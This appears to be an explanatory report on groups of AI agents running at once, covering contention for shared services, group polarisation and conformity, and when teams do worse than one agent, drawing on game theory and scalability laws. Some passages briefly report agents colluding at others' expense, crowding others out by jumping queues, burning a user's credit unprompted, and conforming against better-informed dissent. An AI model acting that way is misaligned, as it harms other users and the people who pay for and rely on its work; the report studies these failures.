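# When many AI agents work at once: competition for shared resources, group polarisation, and whether adding agents makes results worse

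## Fleets, teams and the three ways they can fail together

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal in a loop. It reasons about the goal, calls a tool such as a web search or a code editor, reads the result and acts again. Developers increasingly run many agents at once. Some put several agents on one job, while others have many agents working for different people at the same time, behind the same online services. Researchers study both as multi-agent systems.

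About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the main internal platform of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 for agents to post on while humans watch, drew around 200,000 verified agents, according to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*. We can't tell from these counts whether the agents help or hinder one another, but they might hinder one another in at least three ways. Agents competing for the same limited resource may overload or waste it. Discussion may push a group of agents towards more extreme or less accurate positions. And a team may do worse than a single agent with the same resources.

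### What an agent sees

People define "agent" differently, and Willison complained in *Building effective agents* that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. He was recommending a piece by two Anthropic engineers, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, who separate agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer sets the sequence of model calls in advance. In an agent, the model chooses its own next step and tools, so nobody can tell from the program how many steps it will take or how many requests it will send.

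*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines the loop exactly. At step *t* the agent has a history, *h*ₜ, of the task and everything it has done and seen so far. The model turns that history into an action, *a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ), where π stands for whatever process the model uses. The action is a tool call, a structured request such as "search the files for 'pandas'". The environment returns an observation, *o*ₜ = *E*(*a*ₜ), perhaps "found 5 files". The program then appends both to the history, and the loop repeats with *h*ₜ₊₁.

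All of this is text, which models process in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers usually charge by the token, and researchers count tokens to measure how much computing a result took. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. When the history is longer than the window, the program cuts it to fit.

An agent acts only on its history, *h*ₜ. It has no information about the queue at the server, nineteen other agents sending the same request, or a teammate's reasons for an odd decision unless a tool result or a message adds it to that history.

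### Teams, fleets and the five arrangements

A fleet is any set of agents running at the same time. A team is a fleet whose members work on a common task. The agents on Moltbook are a fleet but not a team, and so are the coding assistants of a hundred engineers at the same firm. Members of such a fleet may never exchange a message, but they still affect one another through the services, files and machines they share.

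Teams differ mainly in who can send messages to whom. Kim and colleagues compare five arrangements, chosen to cover the common patterns. Suppose the job is a report on whether a company should buy a competitor.

A single agent can read the news, then the regulatory filings, and then work through the accounts. Everything it has learned is in one history, at least until that history outgrows the context window.

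Several independent agents can each work on the question without communicating, after which a final step merges their outputs. In Kim and colleagues' version, this step just joins the texts, with no vote or cross-checking, so that any difference from the single agent comes only from working in parallel.

An orchestrator can divide the job among other agents, giving the filings to one and the news to another, and then combine their results, over several rounds if necessary. To do this, it must actually be able to direct the other agents. Science News describes how the journalist Evan Ratliff set up a start-up staffed by agents and prompted one of them, Kyle, to be its chief executive, but Kyle had no technical means of directing the others, and they weren't set up to follow him.

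Agents can also work as peers. Each can message all the others, and they debate in rounds until they reach a consensus. Peers need a rule for when to stop. Ratliff once asked his agents about their weekend and then logged off, and they kept planning a company hike until they had used up his $30 of prepaid credit.

The fifth arrangement is a mixture, with an orchestrator in charge and some direct messages between the agents under it.

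These designs differ a good deal in how much computation they use. The table gives the approximate number of model calls for each design, where *k* is the most steps one agent may take and *n* is the number of agents. It also gives the coordination overhead that Kim and colleagues report. Overhead is the percentage of extra turns a team takes compared with a single agent, (*T*team − *T*one) / *T*one × 100%, where *T* is the number of turns of the loop. Other researchers count tokens instead.

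| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Model calls, roughly | Coordination overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | nobody | *k* | 0% |
| Independent agents, merged outputs | each agent with the merging step only | *nk* | 58% |
| Orchestrator | orchestrator with each agent | *nk* × rounds of delegation | 285% |
| Peers | every agent with every other | *nk* × rounds of debate | 263% |
| Mixture | orchestrator with each agent, plus some peers | the orchestrator's count plus peer rounds | 515% |

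An overhead of 285% means the team took nearly four times as many turns as the single agent. The extra turns may be worth the money, but because of them, a better result from the team is, on its own, weak evidence for using teams.

### Contention

Twenty coding agents might share one API key, the credential an online service uses to identify a customer and count that customer's requests. The service has a rate limit, a cap on requests (or tokens) per minute. If the limit is 60 requests and each agent sends five a minute, the service receives 100 and refuses 40. If the agents resend all the refused requests, the service receives 140 in the next minute, made up of 100 new requests and 40 retries.

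A resource's capacity is the number of requests it can serve in one period. An overload is a period in which requests exceed capacity, and resource contention is the competition that causes it. Agents can also waste capacity by leaving it unused. If all twenty agents respond to refused requests by pausing for the same five minutes, the service sits idle and then receives all their requests at once.

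Human customers would probably spread out a little, if only because their temperaments differ, but copies of one model may not. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic's red team, a group that probes the company's models for dangerous behaviour, describes an experiment in which 30 agents on the same model came online together to build a game. Eighteen of them each created a branch of the code named "mvp-game-loop". A name clash is trivial, but it would matter more if the agents all chose the same server or the same time to retry.

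In the API-key example, each agent acts sensibly on what it can see, but the joint result is bad. This is what "collective failure" means. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a similar definition in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, describing failures that arise from interaction and that nobody could predict from any single agent in isolation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that safety tests on one agent at a time will not find such failures.

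The boundaries of contention are blurry. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, some agents pay to jump a queue for cheap computing time and crowd the others out. This is sensible for each of them, but less innocent than retrying a refused request. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues, includes a table of case studies with separate columns for miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Contention can be miscoordination or conflict, depending on whether a better schedule would have satisfied all the agents. Collusion is a different problem, in which agents coordinate too well, at someone else's expense.

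### Two things called polarisation

Suppose a panel of five agents has to judge a risky plan, such as moving a hospital's records to a new system over a single weekend. Each agent rates its support for the plan from 0 to 10, and the scores are 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, an average of 6.8. The agents then exchange arguments and score again, giving 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, an average of 8.4. This is group polarisation: after discussion, a group's average position shifts further in the direction it already leaned, which here was in favour of the plan. The agents' scores also ended up closer together than they began.

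In everyday speech, "polarisation" usually means splitting into opposed camps, which is nearly the reverse of group polarisation. Had the second round of scores been 3, 3, 9, 9 and 10, the average would still be 6.8, but the panel would have split into two camps. Group polarisation concerns how the average moves, not how opinions spread out and cluster. Either can happen without the other, so a study that measures only the spread of opinions cannot show whether group polarisation occurred.

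Neither effect is necessarily a mistake. If one agent on the panel knew that the new system had already passed a full rehearsal, the others were right to move. The worry is that agents will move without such a reason. Conformity means changing an answer because others hold a different one, without new evidence. Huang and colleagues study a form of conformity they call majority sway bias, in which the larger group's view decides the outcome, sometimes against better-informed dissent. Conformity can produce group polarisation, but it can also pull a group back to the middle. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Science News that groups of agents look for a compromise even when all of them know which member is the expert, because they are "too agreeable". On a panel with one well-informed extreme member, that tendency would make the verdict more moderate and less accurate. Whether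 a group became more extreme is therefore a separate question from whether it became less accurate, and answering the second requires a task with a known right answer.

### Underperformance, and worse than what

The simplest way for a team to fail is to use four agents for a job that one could do. Kim and colleagues give an example from a planning test set in the video game Minecraft, where the task was to craft a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns. When an orchestrator divided the task among three other agents, one researched the recipe, which was available instantly, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and the third did the crafting. Each did its part competently, but the team used its budget on messages about a job that didn't need to be divided.

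Other jobs can be divided, such as the takeover report, where different agents can handle news and filings mostly independently. Across Kim and colleagues' six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team ranged from an 80.8% gain over a single agent to a 70.0% loss, so a general verdict on teams would be of little use.

Percentages like these need a stated comparison, usually the single-agent baseline, which is the result of one agent on the same task. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) reports that this baseline is the most robust predictor of whether extra agents help, and that the better one agent already does, the less there is to gain.

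If five agents together use five times as many tokens as one, a win for the team may show only that more computing helps. An equal-budget comparison lets the single agent use as much of some stated resource (tokens, turns or money) as the team. But equal limits don't guarantee equal use. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, giving the single agent more rounds to make up for working alone, yet their overhead figures show that the teams took many more turns in practice. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents working together, holds the total workload equal instead, and there too cooperating agents do much worse than one.

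Majority voting over samples, also called self-consistency, means asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. This uses more computing than asking once, but less than teamwork, and involves no exchange between agents. A debate among agents that does no better has therefore gained nothing from the exchange.

Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities shows how much the choice of comparison can change a result. A swarm of 45 agents that coordinated on a shared forum found 266 vulnerabilities, while independent agents on the same model, each assigned its own section of code, found 21. But the swarm used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million, so the swarm found only about three times as many per token. Roughly half of the swarm's finds were also outside the directories the independent agents were told to search. When Anthropic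 counted only vulnerabilities in the directories both methods covered, the two seemed comparable. Both methods used multiple agents, so the comparison is evidence about whether coordination beats plain parallel work, but not about whether a team beats one agent.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show what must follow if agents behave in a certain way, for instance if every refused agent retries at once, but experiments are needed to find out whether language models do behave that way. Controlled experiments are the best guide to causes because they vary one thing, such as the arrangement of the team, and keep the rest fixed. However, they tend to use short tasks and small teams. Load tests increase the traffic to a real service until it slows or refuses requests. They locate the breaking point well, but a script that sends requests at a steady rate is a poor substitute for agents that react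 to being refused. Audits check whether both sides of published comparisons had the same budget. An audit can remove a reason to favour teams without providing a reason to favour single agents. Records of real runs have the scale that experiments lack, but they usually have no baseline because nobody repeated the same job with one agent.

Experimental evidence of every kind also ages quickly. The strongest models in Kim and colleagues' study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, groups of 80 agents running the older Claude models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left most of their proposed code changes unmerged, while agents running newer models merged most of theirs. Agents on some of the newer models did this largely by staying out of each other's files.

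## Theory: many agents wanting the same limited resource

The standard models of contention predate language models by decades and describe bar-goers, drivers and herdsmen. They also apply to AI agents sharing one API key, because they assume only that many parties want the same thing, that there isn't enough for all of them at once, and that none of them can see what the others are about to do.

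### The El Farol bar

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes a puzzle based on crowding at El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Every week, 100 people decide whether to go, without talking to one another. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up, and they know only how many came in past weeks.

No forecast can be right if everyone shares it, because they will all go to the bar when they expect a quiet night and all stay home when they expect a crowd. Arthur, an economist, concluded that logic alone gives no correct choice and that people must rely on rules of thumb, so he simulated people doing that. He wrote several dozen rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" and "the same as five weeks ago", and gave each simulated person a few at random. Each person then acted on whichever of their rules had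 been the most accurate so far.

Average attendance settled at 60 throughout his experiments. It corrects itself because, if 70% of the rules in use predict a crowd for a while, only about 30 people come, and the rules that predict low numbers become accurate again. Challet's *Shedding light on El Farol* later showed that simple automata with no reasoning ability also gather around capacity, so Arthur's result doesn't depend on clever customers. But *Algorithm stickiness and the memory extent delimit the rationality of El Farol attendees* cites an analysis that narrows the average only to between half the population and capacity, which here means between 50 and 60.

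Either way, the result describes only average attendance, which can be good even if the bar is packed one week and empty the next. It also depends on people holding different rules. Arthur left his readers to consider what would happen if everyone held the same ones. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) repeats his answer for the extreme case, in which people with the same tools of analysis, and no randomness, all make the same wrong decision. Twenty copies of one AI model reading the same status page are close to that case.

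### How similarity turns into waste

Suppose 100 agents share a service with 60 places a round, and each asks for a place with probability 0.6. On average they ask for 60 places. How far demand strays from that average depends on *r*, the correlation between any two agents' choices, which is 0 if the agents choose independently and 1 if they always do the same thing. For *N* agents that each ask with probability *q*, Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive the variance of total demand:

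Var(demand) = *Nq*(1 − *q*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

If *N* agents each request the resource with probability *q*, independently of one another, the variance in the number of requests is *Nq*(1 − *q*). If every pair of agents has correlation *r*, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (*N* − 1)*r*, because each agent is correlated with *N* − 1 others. In a fleet of 100, a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the variance, but that correlation is too small to notice by watching two agents.

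When the agents choose independently, the variance of demand is 24 and the standard deviation is just under 5. The service turns a few agents away in some rounds, has a few places left over in others, and fills about 58 of its 60 places on average. If all 100 agents instead follow one shared coin that comes up "ask" 60% of the time, demand is either 100 or 0. The service then fills all 60 places in 60% of rounds and none in the rest, an average of 36. Each agent still asks in 60% of rounds, so testing one agent on its own would not reveal the change.

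| How the agents choose | Correlation *r* | Standard deviation of demand | Average places filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rota sends exactly 60 each round | −1/99 | 0 | 60 |
| Each follows its own coin | 0 | 4.9 | 58 |
| Each follows a shared coin a third of the time, at random, and otherwise its own | 1/9 | 17 | 52 |
| All follow one shared coin | 1 | 49 | 36 |

These figures assume that an overloaded service still serves 60 agents and refuses the rest. The bar problem has a harsher rule, in which overcrowding spoils the evening for everyone who came. Mori and Johnson use this rule in their experiments with language-model agents. Under it, independent agents asking with probability 0.6 get a total of about 30 good places a round, and agents following a shared coin never get any. Independent agents do better if they ask less often. With a probability of 0.5, demand rarely exceeds 60 and about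 49 agents a round get a good place.

The best probability of asking also depends on what counts as success. Mori and Johnson calculate that when three agents compete for one place and each asks with probability 1/3, the service is overloaded in 25.9% of rounds. But in their game, an agent also wins by staying away from an overloaded round. The probability that maximises the number of winners is 1/2, which overloads the service in half of all rounds. Rewarding agents for guessing correctly is therefore different from rewarding them for keeping the service within its limits.

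### How much variety is enough

Arthur's rules were an unsystematic mix, so it is hard to say how much variety the bar problem needed. Variety can be counted in the minority game, which Challet and Zhang introduced in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997). An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the smaller side win. Players know only which side won in each of the last *M* rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible record of those rounds. There are 2^*M* possible records and therefore 2^(2^*M*) strategies, which is 16 when *M* is 2 and 65,536 when *M* is 4. Each player draws a few strategies at random and plays whichever would have won most often so far.

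If one player wins alone, nearly half the others could have joined the winning side without harming anyone. Large swings in the number of players on each side therefore mean many missed wins. In simulations with 1,001 players, Challet and Zhang found smaller swings when the players had longer memories. Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, then measured the swings for 101 players with two strategies each. With short memories, the group did much worse than if everyone had tossed a coin. It did best with a memory of six rounds, where it beat coin-tossing, and its results moved back towards the coin-tossing level as memories grew longer.

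Savit and colleagues explain why short memories are so bad. The first time a particular record of past winners comes up, the players split roughly evenly. If side 1 wins, every strategy that recommends side 1 after that record gains a point. The next time the same record comes up, a player will choose side 0 only if both of their strategies recommend it, which is true of about a quarter of players. The other three quarters choose side 1 and lose. The points are then level again, and the cycle restarts. So many players make the same choice without communicating because they read the same record and score their strategies in the same way.

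In *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market*, Johnson, Hart and Hui describe players using the same strategy as a crowd that moves together. With *q* = 1/2, the variance formula gives about *N*²/4 if everyone is in one crowd (*r* = 1) and *N*/4 if players act independently (*r* = 0). For 101 players, that is a standard deviation of about 50 instead of 5. Players using the opposite strategy form an "anticrowd" that cancels some of the crowd's movement, which is how a group can do better than if everyone tossed a coin.

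Larger groups need more varied strategies. Savit and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the ratio of 2^*M* to *N*, with the best results near one half, so a range of strategies that works well for ten agents may be far too narrow for a thousand.

Challet and Zhang also tried repeatedly replacing the worst player with a copy of the best. When they let one strategy change in each copy, the swings shrank over time. When the copies were exact, the population eventually consisted of clones of a single player, and they report "tremendous waste". Picking the model that scores best alone and running a thousand copies of it is similar, though the players in this game are lookup tables and cannot reason about one another. Longer memories helped in the game, up to a point. Mori and Johnson, by contrast, report more overload with larger language models than with smaller ones, but their comparison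 did not hold everything else fixed.

### Stable outcomes, and what selfishness costs

Both games have stable outcomes. A pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is an arrangement in which each player makes a definite choice and nobody gains by switching alone. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that at least one exists in every game in the class now called congestion games. In these games, what a player gains or loses by using a resource depends only on how many players use it.

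Let *c*ⱼ(*k*) be the cost to each user of resource *j* when *k* players use it. Each resource in use contributes *c*ⱼ(1) + *c*ⱼ(2) + …, up to its current number of users, to a total over all resources. When one player switches, this total changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost. A player who switches to reduce their own cost therefore lowers the total, and since there are finitely many possible arrangements, such switches must eventually stop.

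But the players have to move one at a time. If 100 agents on a busy server all notice an idle server and switch to it together, it becomes as busy as the first one was. At El Farol, any group of 60 could be the ones who go (if exactly 60 still counts as comfortable), and there are more than 10²⁸ such groups. Identical agents have no basis for settling on the same group.

A stable outcome can also be a poor one. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, study networks in which each user takes the quickest path given everyone else's traffic. The classic example uses two routes, but it works equally well with two services shared by 100 agents. The first service always takes 100 seconds, and the second takes one second for each agent using it. All 100 agents choose the second service, since it is never slower, and all of them wait 100 seconds. If half had used the first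 service, the average wait would have been 75 seconds. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, give the usual explanation that users do not bear the delays they cause others.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that this ratio of 4/3 is the worst possible when delays rise in a straight line with traffic and each user is a tiny part of it. For other kinds of delay, as Qiu and Yang note, the loss has no upper limit. If the shared service takes 100 × (*m*/100)¹⁰ seconds with *m* users, it stays fast until it is nearly full and then slows abruptly. Selfish agents still all choose it and wait 100 seconds, although moving ten of them to the fixed service would cut the average to about 41 seconds. Servers that slow down only when almost saturated are closer to this example than to the straight line, so the 4/3 limit may not apply to them.

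### Old information and accurate information

Agents often choose a server by checking a status page, which is slightly out of date. Michael Mitzenmacher's *How Useful Is Old Information?* (2000) analyses this problem in a model where each job goes to a server chosen using outdated queue lengths.

Suppose two servers can each process 60 jobs a minute, 100 new jobs arrive every minute, and a board showing the queue lengths is updated only at the start of each minute. The board lists 10 jobs waiting at the left server and 20 at the right. All 100 new jobs go left because that queue is shorter, and a minute later 50 are waiting there and none on the right. The next 100 go right, leaving 40 there and none on the left, and the jobs keep switching sides in this way. An even split would have cleared both queues within two minutes. The board was correct at each update, but the agents kept relying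 on it for a full minute while their own choices made it out of date. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports that language-model agents swung between two simulated servers in much this way.

Mitzenmacher's remedy uses less of the information. Each job picks two servers at random and joins the one with the shorter listed queue. In a pool of 100 servers, the server with the shortest listed queue then gets about 2% of new jobs instead of all of them.

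Making the board faster and more accurate sometimes makes things worse. Suppose 100 agents choose between two services. The steady one takes 18 seconds with up to 60 users, and each further user adds 0.15 seconds for everyone there. The erratic one takes 0.15 seconds per user, but in half of all rounds a fault adds 24 seconds. If agents can't tell when the fault is present, 40 of them will use the erratic service, where they expect to wait 6 seconds plus an average of 12 for the fault. The steady service also takes 18 seconds, so no agent gains by switching.

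Now the operator publishes an accurate fault report. In good rounds all 100 agents use the erratic service and wait 15 seconds. In bad rounds they all use the steady one and wait 24. The average wait rises from 18 seconds to 19.5, although each agent is right to act on the report, because the agents' ignorance had previously kept the two services in balance. A scheduler with the same report could cut the average to about 17.4 seconds by sending 60 agents to the erratic service in good rounds and 25 in bad ones. The report is therefore useful, but the agents lose its benefit because each acts on it separately.

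### Resources that run out

Bandwidth and request slots refill, so an overload affects only the minute in which it happens, unless refused agents resend their requests, which can overload the next minute too (the section on load tests covers these retry storms). Unused slots can't be saved for later, whereas fish that nobody catches today are still there tomorrow.

If a lake holds at most 1,000 fish, and the fish left after each year's catch increase by a quarter, a fleet can take 200 a year indefinitely. If it takes 300 a year, the lake is empty in the fifth year, after a total catch of just under 1,500. A fixed budget doesn't regrow, so any steady rate of use eventually exhausts it.

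When a resource refills, average demand above capacity and large swings around that average both cause waste. With a large stock, swings matter much less than the average, because a quiet year partly makes up for a busy one. Correlated agents are therefore a particular danger to services whose capacity refills. The main risk to a shared budget is agents that each take a bit too much.

Garrett Hardin, a biologist, gave the best-known account of that second problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). In his example, herdsmen share an open pasture. Each herdsman gets all the proceeds from any animal he adds, but everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought only private ownership or enforced limits could prevent this.

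Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, replied with case studies in *Governing the Commons* (1990). At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers who had been fighting over the best sites listed the fishing sites and the licensed fishers. They assigned starting sites by lot, and each boat moved to the next site every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers mostly enforced this themselves, since anyone with a good site that day would notice an intruder. Ostrom also described fisheries where no such system became established.

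Hardin and Ostrom assume different conditions, so their accounts conflict less than is often thought. Hardin's herdsmen have no agreed limits and no way to enforce any on one another. Ostrom's successful groups knew who their members were, could talk, watched one another and punished cheating, usually lightly at first. Agents working for unrelated customers are more like Hardin's herdsmen. Agents inside one company could have all the arrangements that Alanya had, but somebody would have to build them.

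### What each remedy needs

Randomising is the simplest remedy. If each agent asks with probability *C*/*N*, where *C* is the capacity, the agents need no messages and no central authority, and in the 100-agent example this leaves an average of only 2 of the 60 places unused. But each agent has to know both numbers. A visitor to El Farol can count the seats, as *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* points out, but not all the people who might have come. The agents in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) know neither number. If a fleet has grown from 100 to 150 and its members still ask with probability 0.6, the service will refuse about 30 requests every round. The agents must also randomise independently, because copies of a program that start their random-number generators from the same seed will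 all make the same choice.

Pricing deals with the harm that users do to one another. In the example with straight-line delays, charging agents the equivalent of 50 seconds of waiting to use the shared service produces the best split, because agents stop joining once the delay reaches 50 seconds. This assumes that agents care about what they spend. It also works less smoothly for copies than for people, who differ in what they will pay, so that a small rise in price puts off only a few of them. If all the agents value a place equally, a small rise past that value switches them all from joining to staying away.

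With reservations, exactly 60 agents turn up each round if they all use their places, so there is neither overload nor waste. But someone has to know who the users are and keep out those without a booking. In the El Farol problem, agents can't communicate, but agents that can might draw up a rota themselves. They would still need a way to break ties, such as a lottery or a numbered list, since identical agents may all propose to go first.

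A queue doesn't require agents to make forecasts. The operator holds excess requests and serves them in turn, so a burst of demand causes delays instead of refusals. This works only if average demand is below capacity and the agents are willing to wait. If a service that can handle 60 requests a minute receives 70, the queue grows by ten a minute and reaches 600 after an hour. If the resource itself can run out, a queue only determines which agents get it before it does.

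## Theory: what adding a member does to a team

Agents on a team can hold one another back even when the services they use have spare capacity, because each depends on the others' work. Engineers, information theorists and voting theorists worked out much of the theory before language models existed. Their results concern different quantities: how fast a team finishes, how much evidence reaches whoever decides, and how often the final answer is right.

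### Serial work and keeping in step

Suppose one agent needs 100 minutes for the report on buying a competitor. It spends 95 of them on reading that several agents could share, and five on a conclusion that one agent has to write after everything else is in. Ten agents would then need 5 + 95/10 = 14.5 minutes, which makes them 6.9 times as fast as one. No number of agents could finish in under five minutes, so the speedup can never exceed 20. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If *s* is the share of the work that only one agent can do at a time, *N* agents are faster than one by a factor of

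*N* / (1 + *s*(*N* − 1))

The formula leaves out the time that agents spend keeping up with one another. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, adds a term for that in what he calls the universal scalability law:

*X*(*N*) = *N* / (1 + *s*(*N* − 1) + *kN*(*N* − 1))

*X*(*N*) is the team's output relative to one agent, and *k* is the extra work needed to keep each pair of members consistent. Doubling a team from ten to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. With illustrative values of *s* = 0.05 and *k* = 0.01, each additional member adds one minute to the time the report takes.

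| Agents | Conclusion (min) | Shared reading (min) | Keeping in step (min) | Total (min) | Speed relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 19 | 4 | 28 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 9 | 23.5 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.75 | 19 | 28.75 | 3.5 |
| 95 | 5 | 1 | 94 | 100 | 1.0 |

Output peaks at about ten agents, because the tenth saves slightly more than a minute of reading and adds a minute of coordination, while the eleventh adds the same coordination but saves less than a minute. In general the peak is at √((1 − *s*)/*k*), and a team whose size is the square of that, here 95, is no faster than a single agent. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) notes that hardly anyone except Gunther has studied what happens past the peak.

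Gunther compares his pair term to Fred Brooks's rule, in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), that adding staff to a late software project delays it further. The psychologist Ivan Steiner used the broader term "process loss" for the gap between what a group could produce and what it does produce. He divided it into losses of motivation and losses of coordination, and Gunther's formula covers only coordination.

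Even at its best size, the team in the example uses up to 235 minutes of agent time (ten agents for 23.5 minutes) on a job that one agent does in 100. Under this law, *X*(*N*) can't exceed *N* as long as *s* and *k* aren't negative, so a team can finish a job sooner than one agent but can't reduce the total work.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had 20 programming subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on earlier ones. When they assigned the subtasks in advance, teams sped up most on the independent subtasks and hardly at all on the chained ones, as the law predicts. The median speedup over all these runs was 1.36. When the agents had to divide the work themselves, it was 0.88, slower than one agent. These agents overwrote one another's files and started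 on subtasks before the earlier ones were finished. The researchers left Gunther's law for future work, so their experiment gives no estimate of *k*.

Both laws take the size of the job as fixed. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people often use extra processors to do a bigger job in the same time. If the report's conclusion still takes five minutes, ten agents who each read for 95 minutes do 9.55 times as much work as one agent. This works only if the extra reading doesn't make the conclusion take longer and the agents need little communication with one another. Gunther remarks that such speedups have been hard to achieve in practice.

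A team can also change *s* and *k*. With an orchestrator, ten agents need only nine channels instead of 45, but all their messages go through one agent, so some of the pair cost becomes serial work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) recommends structured coordination to limit overhead. Human work can also be serial. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), the share of work that agents can't speed up is the share that needs human judgement. If someone has to approve every design decision, extra agents will mostly wait for that person.

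### What a message leaves out

An agent that reads a 200-page filing for its team has to pass on what it found, usually as a summary. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, build a case for single agents on this, using a standard result called the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent would have in its context, and *M* the messages that some agent writes after reading *C*. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C*) is the amount by which knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, measured in bits. Since *M* is made from *C* and nothing else,

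*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*)

An agent holding *C* could write the same messages to itself and then make the decision their recipient would have made. Its lowest achievable error rate therefore can't be higher than the recipient's.

If a question has four equally likely answers and the filing determines which is correct, the filing carries two bits of information about the answer. A summary that rules out only two of the four carries one bit, so even a perfect reader of the summary is right only half the time. But a summary that gives the correct answer keeps both bits. The inequality shows that passing on a message can't add information, but it doesn't show that some must be lost.

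The argument also assumes that an agent uses everything in its context, but language models often miss things in long contexts. Tran and Kiela account for this by replacing *C* with a degraded version that represents what the agent effectively takes in. The inequality doesn't establish whether the messages carry more or less information than this degraded context. If a single agent overlooks a pension liability on page 180, another agent given only the last 50 pages might find and report it. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up as a single agent's use of its context gets worse. The section on equal computing budgets describes their experiments testing this.

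The argument doesn't apply if the evidence starts out divided among the agents, because then no agent has *C*. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) states the exact condition. If the agents' private evidence adds nothing about the answer beyond what they all share, no discussion can add anything either. If it does add something, discussion might help. Sometimes the evidence is useful only in combination. Suppose three agents each hold a random 0 or 1, and the question is whether the total is odd. Knowing any two of the numbers still leaves a 50% chance that the total is odd, but knowing all three gives the answer.

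Dividing the evidence among agents is necessary for a gain of this kind but doesn't ensure one, since the agents still have to disclose what they know and understand what they are told. Giving all the evidence to one agent might be simpler than using a team, though access rules or the volume of evidence may prevent this.

The inequality also doesn't cover a worker that runs a new search or test, because the worker brings back evidence that wasn't in *C*. And a real model can improve its answer by thinking for longer about the same evidence. Discussion is one way to do that, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that we can't use the inequality to determine whether debate or independent voting does better for the same number of tokens.

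### Votes from copies of one model

Agents can avoid long messages by each answering separately and then voting. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its conditions. There are two options and each voter picks one. All voters have the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is above one half, and they vote independently. For an odd number of voters *N*, the majority is right with probability

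*P*(*N*) = the sum, over all *j* > *N*/2, of C(*N*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *j*)

where C(*N*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* voters out of *N*. This probability rises with *N* and approaches 1. If *p* is 0.7, five voters are right 84% of the time and fifteen are right 95% of the time. Below one half the theorem works in reverse, and five voters with *p* = 0.4 are right only 32% of the time.

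Those figures are averages over all possible votes. Once the votes are known, the chance that the majority is right depends on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The group is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when it splits 8–6. Two advisers who agree are as reliable as that 8–6 majority, because both have a margin of two votes.

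With more than two possible answers, a group can do well even if *p* is below one half. If each agent is right 40% of the time and its errors fall evenly on six wrong answers, each wrong answer gets about 10% of the votes and the right one wins easily.

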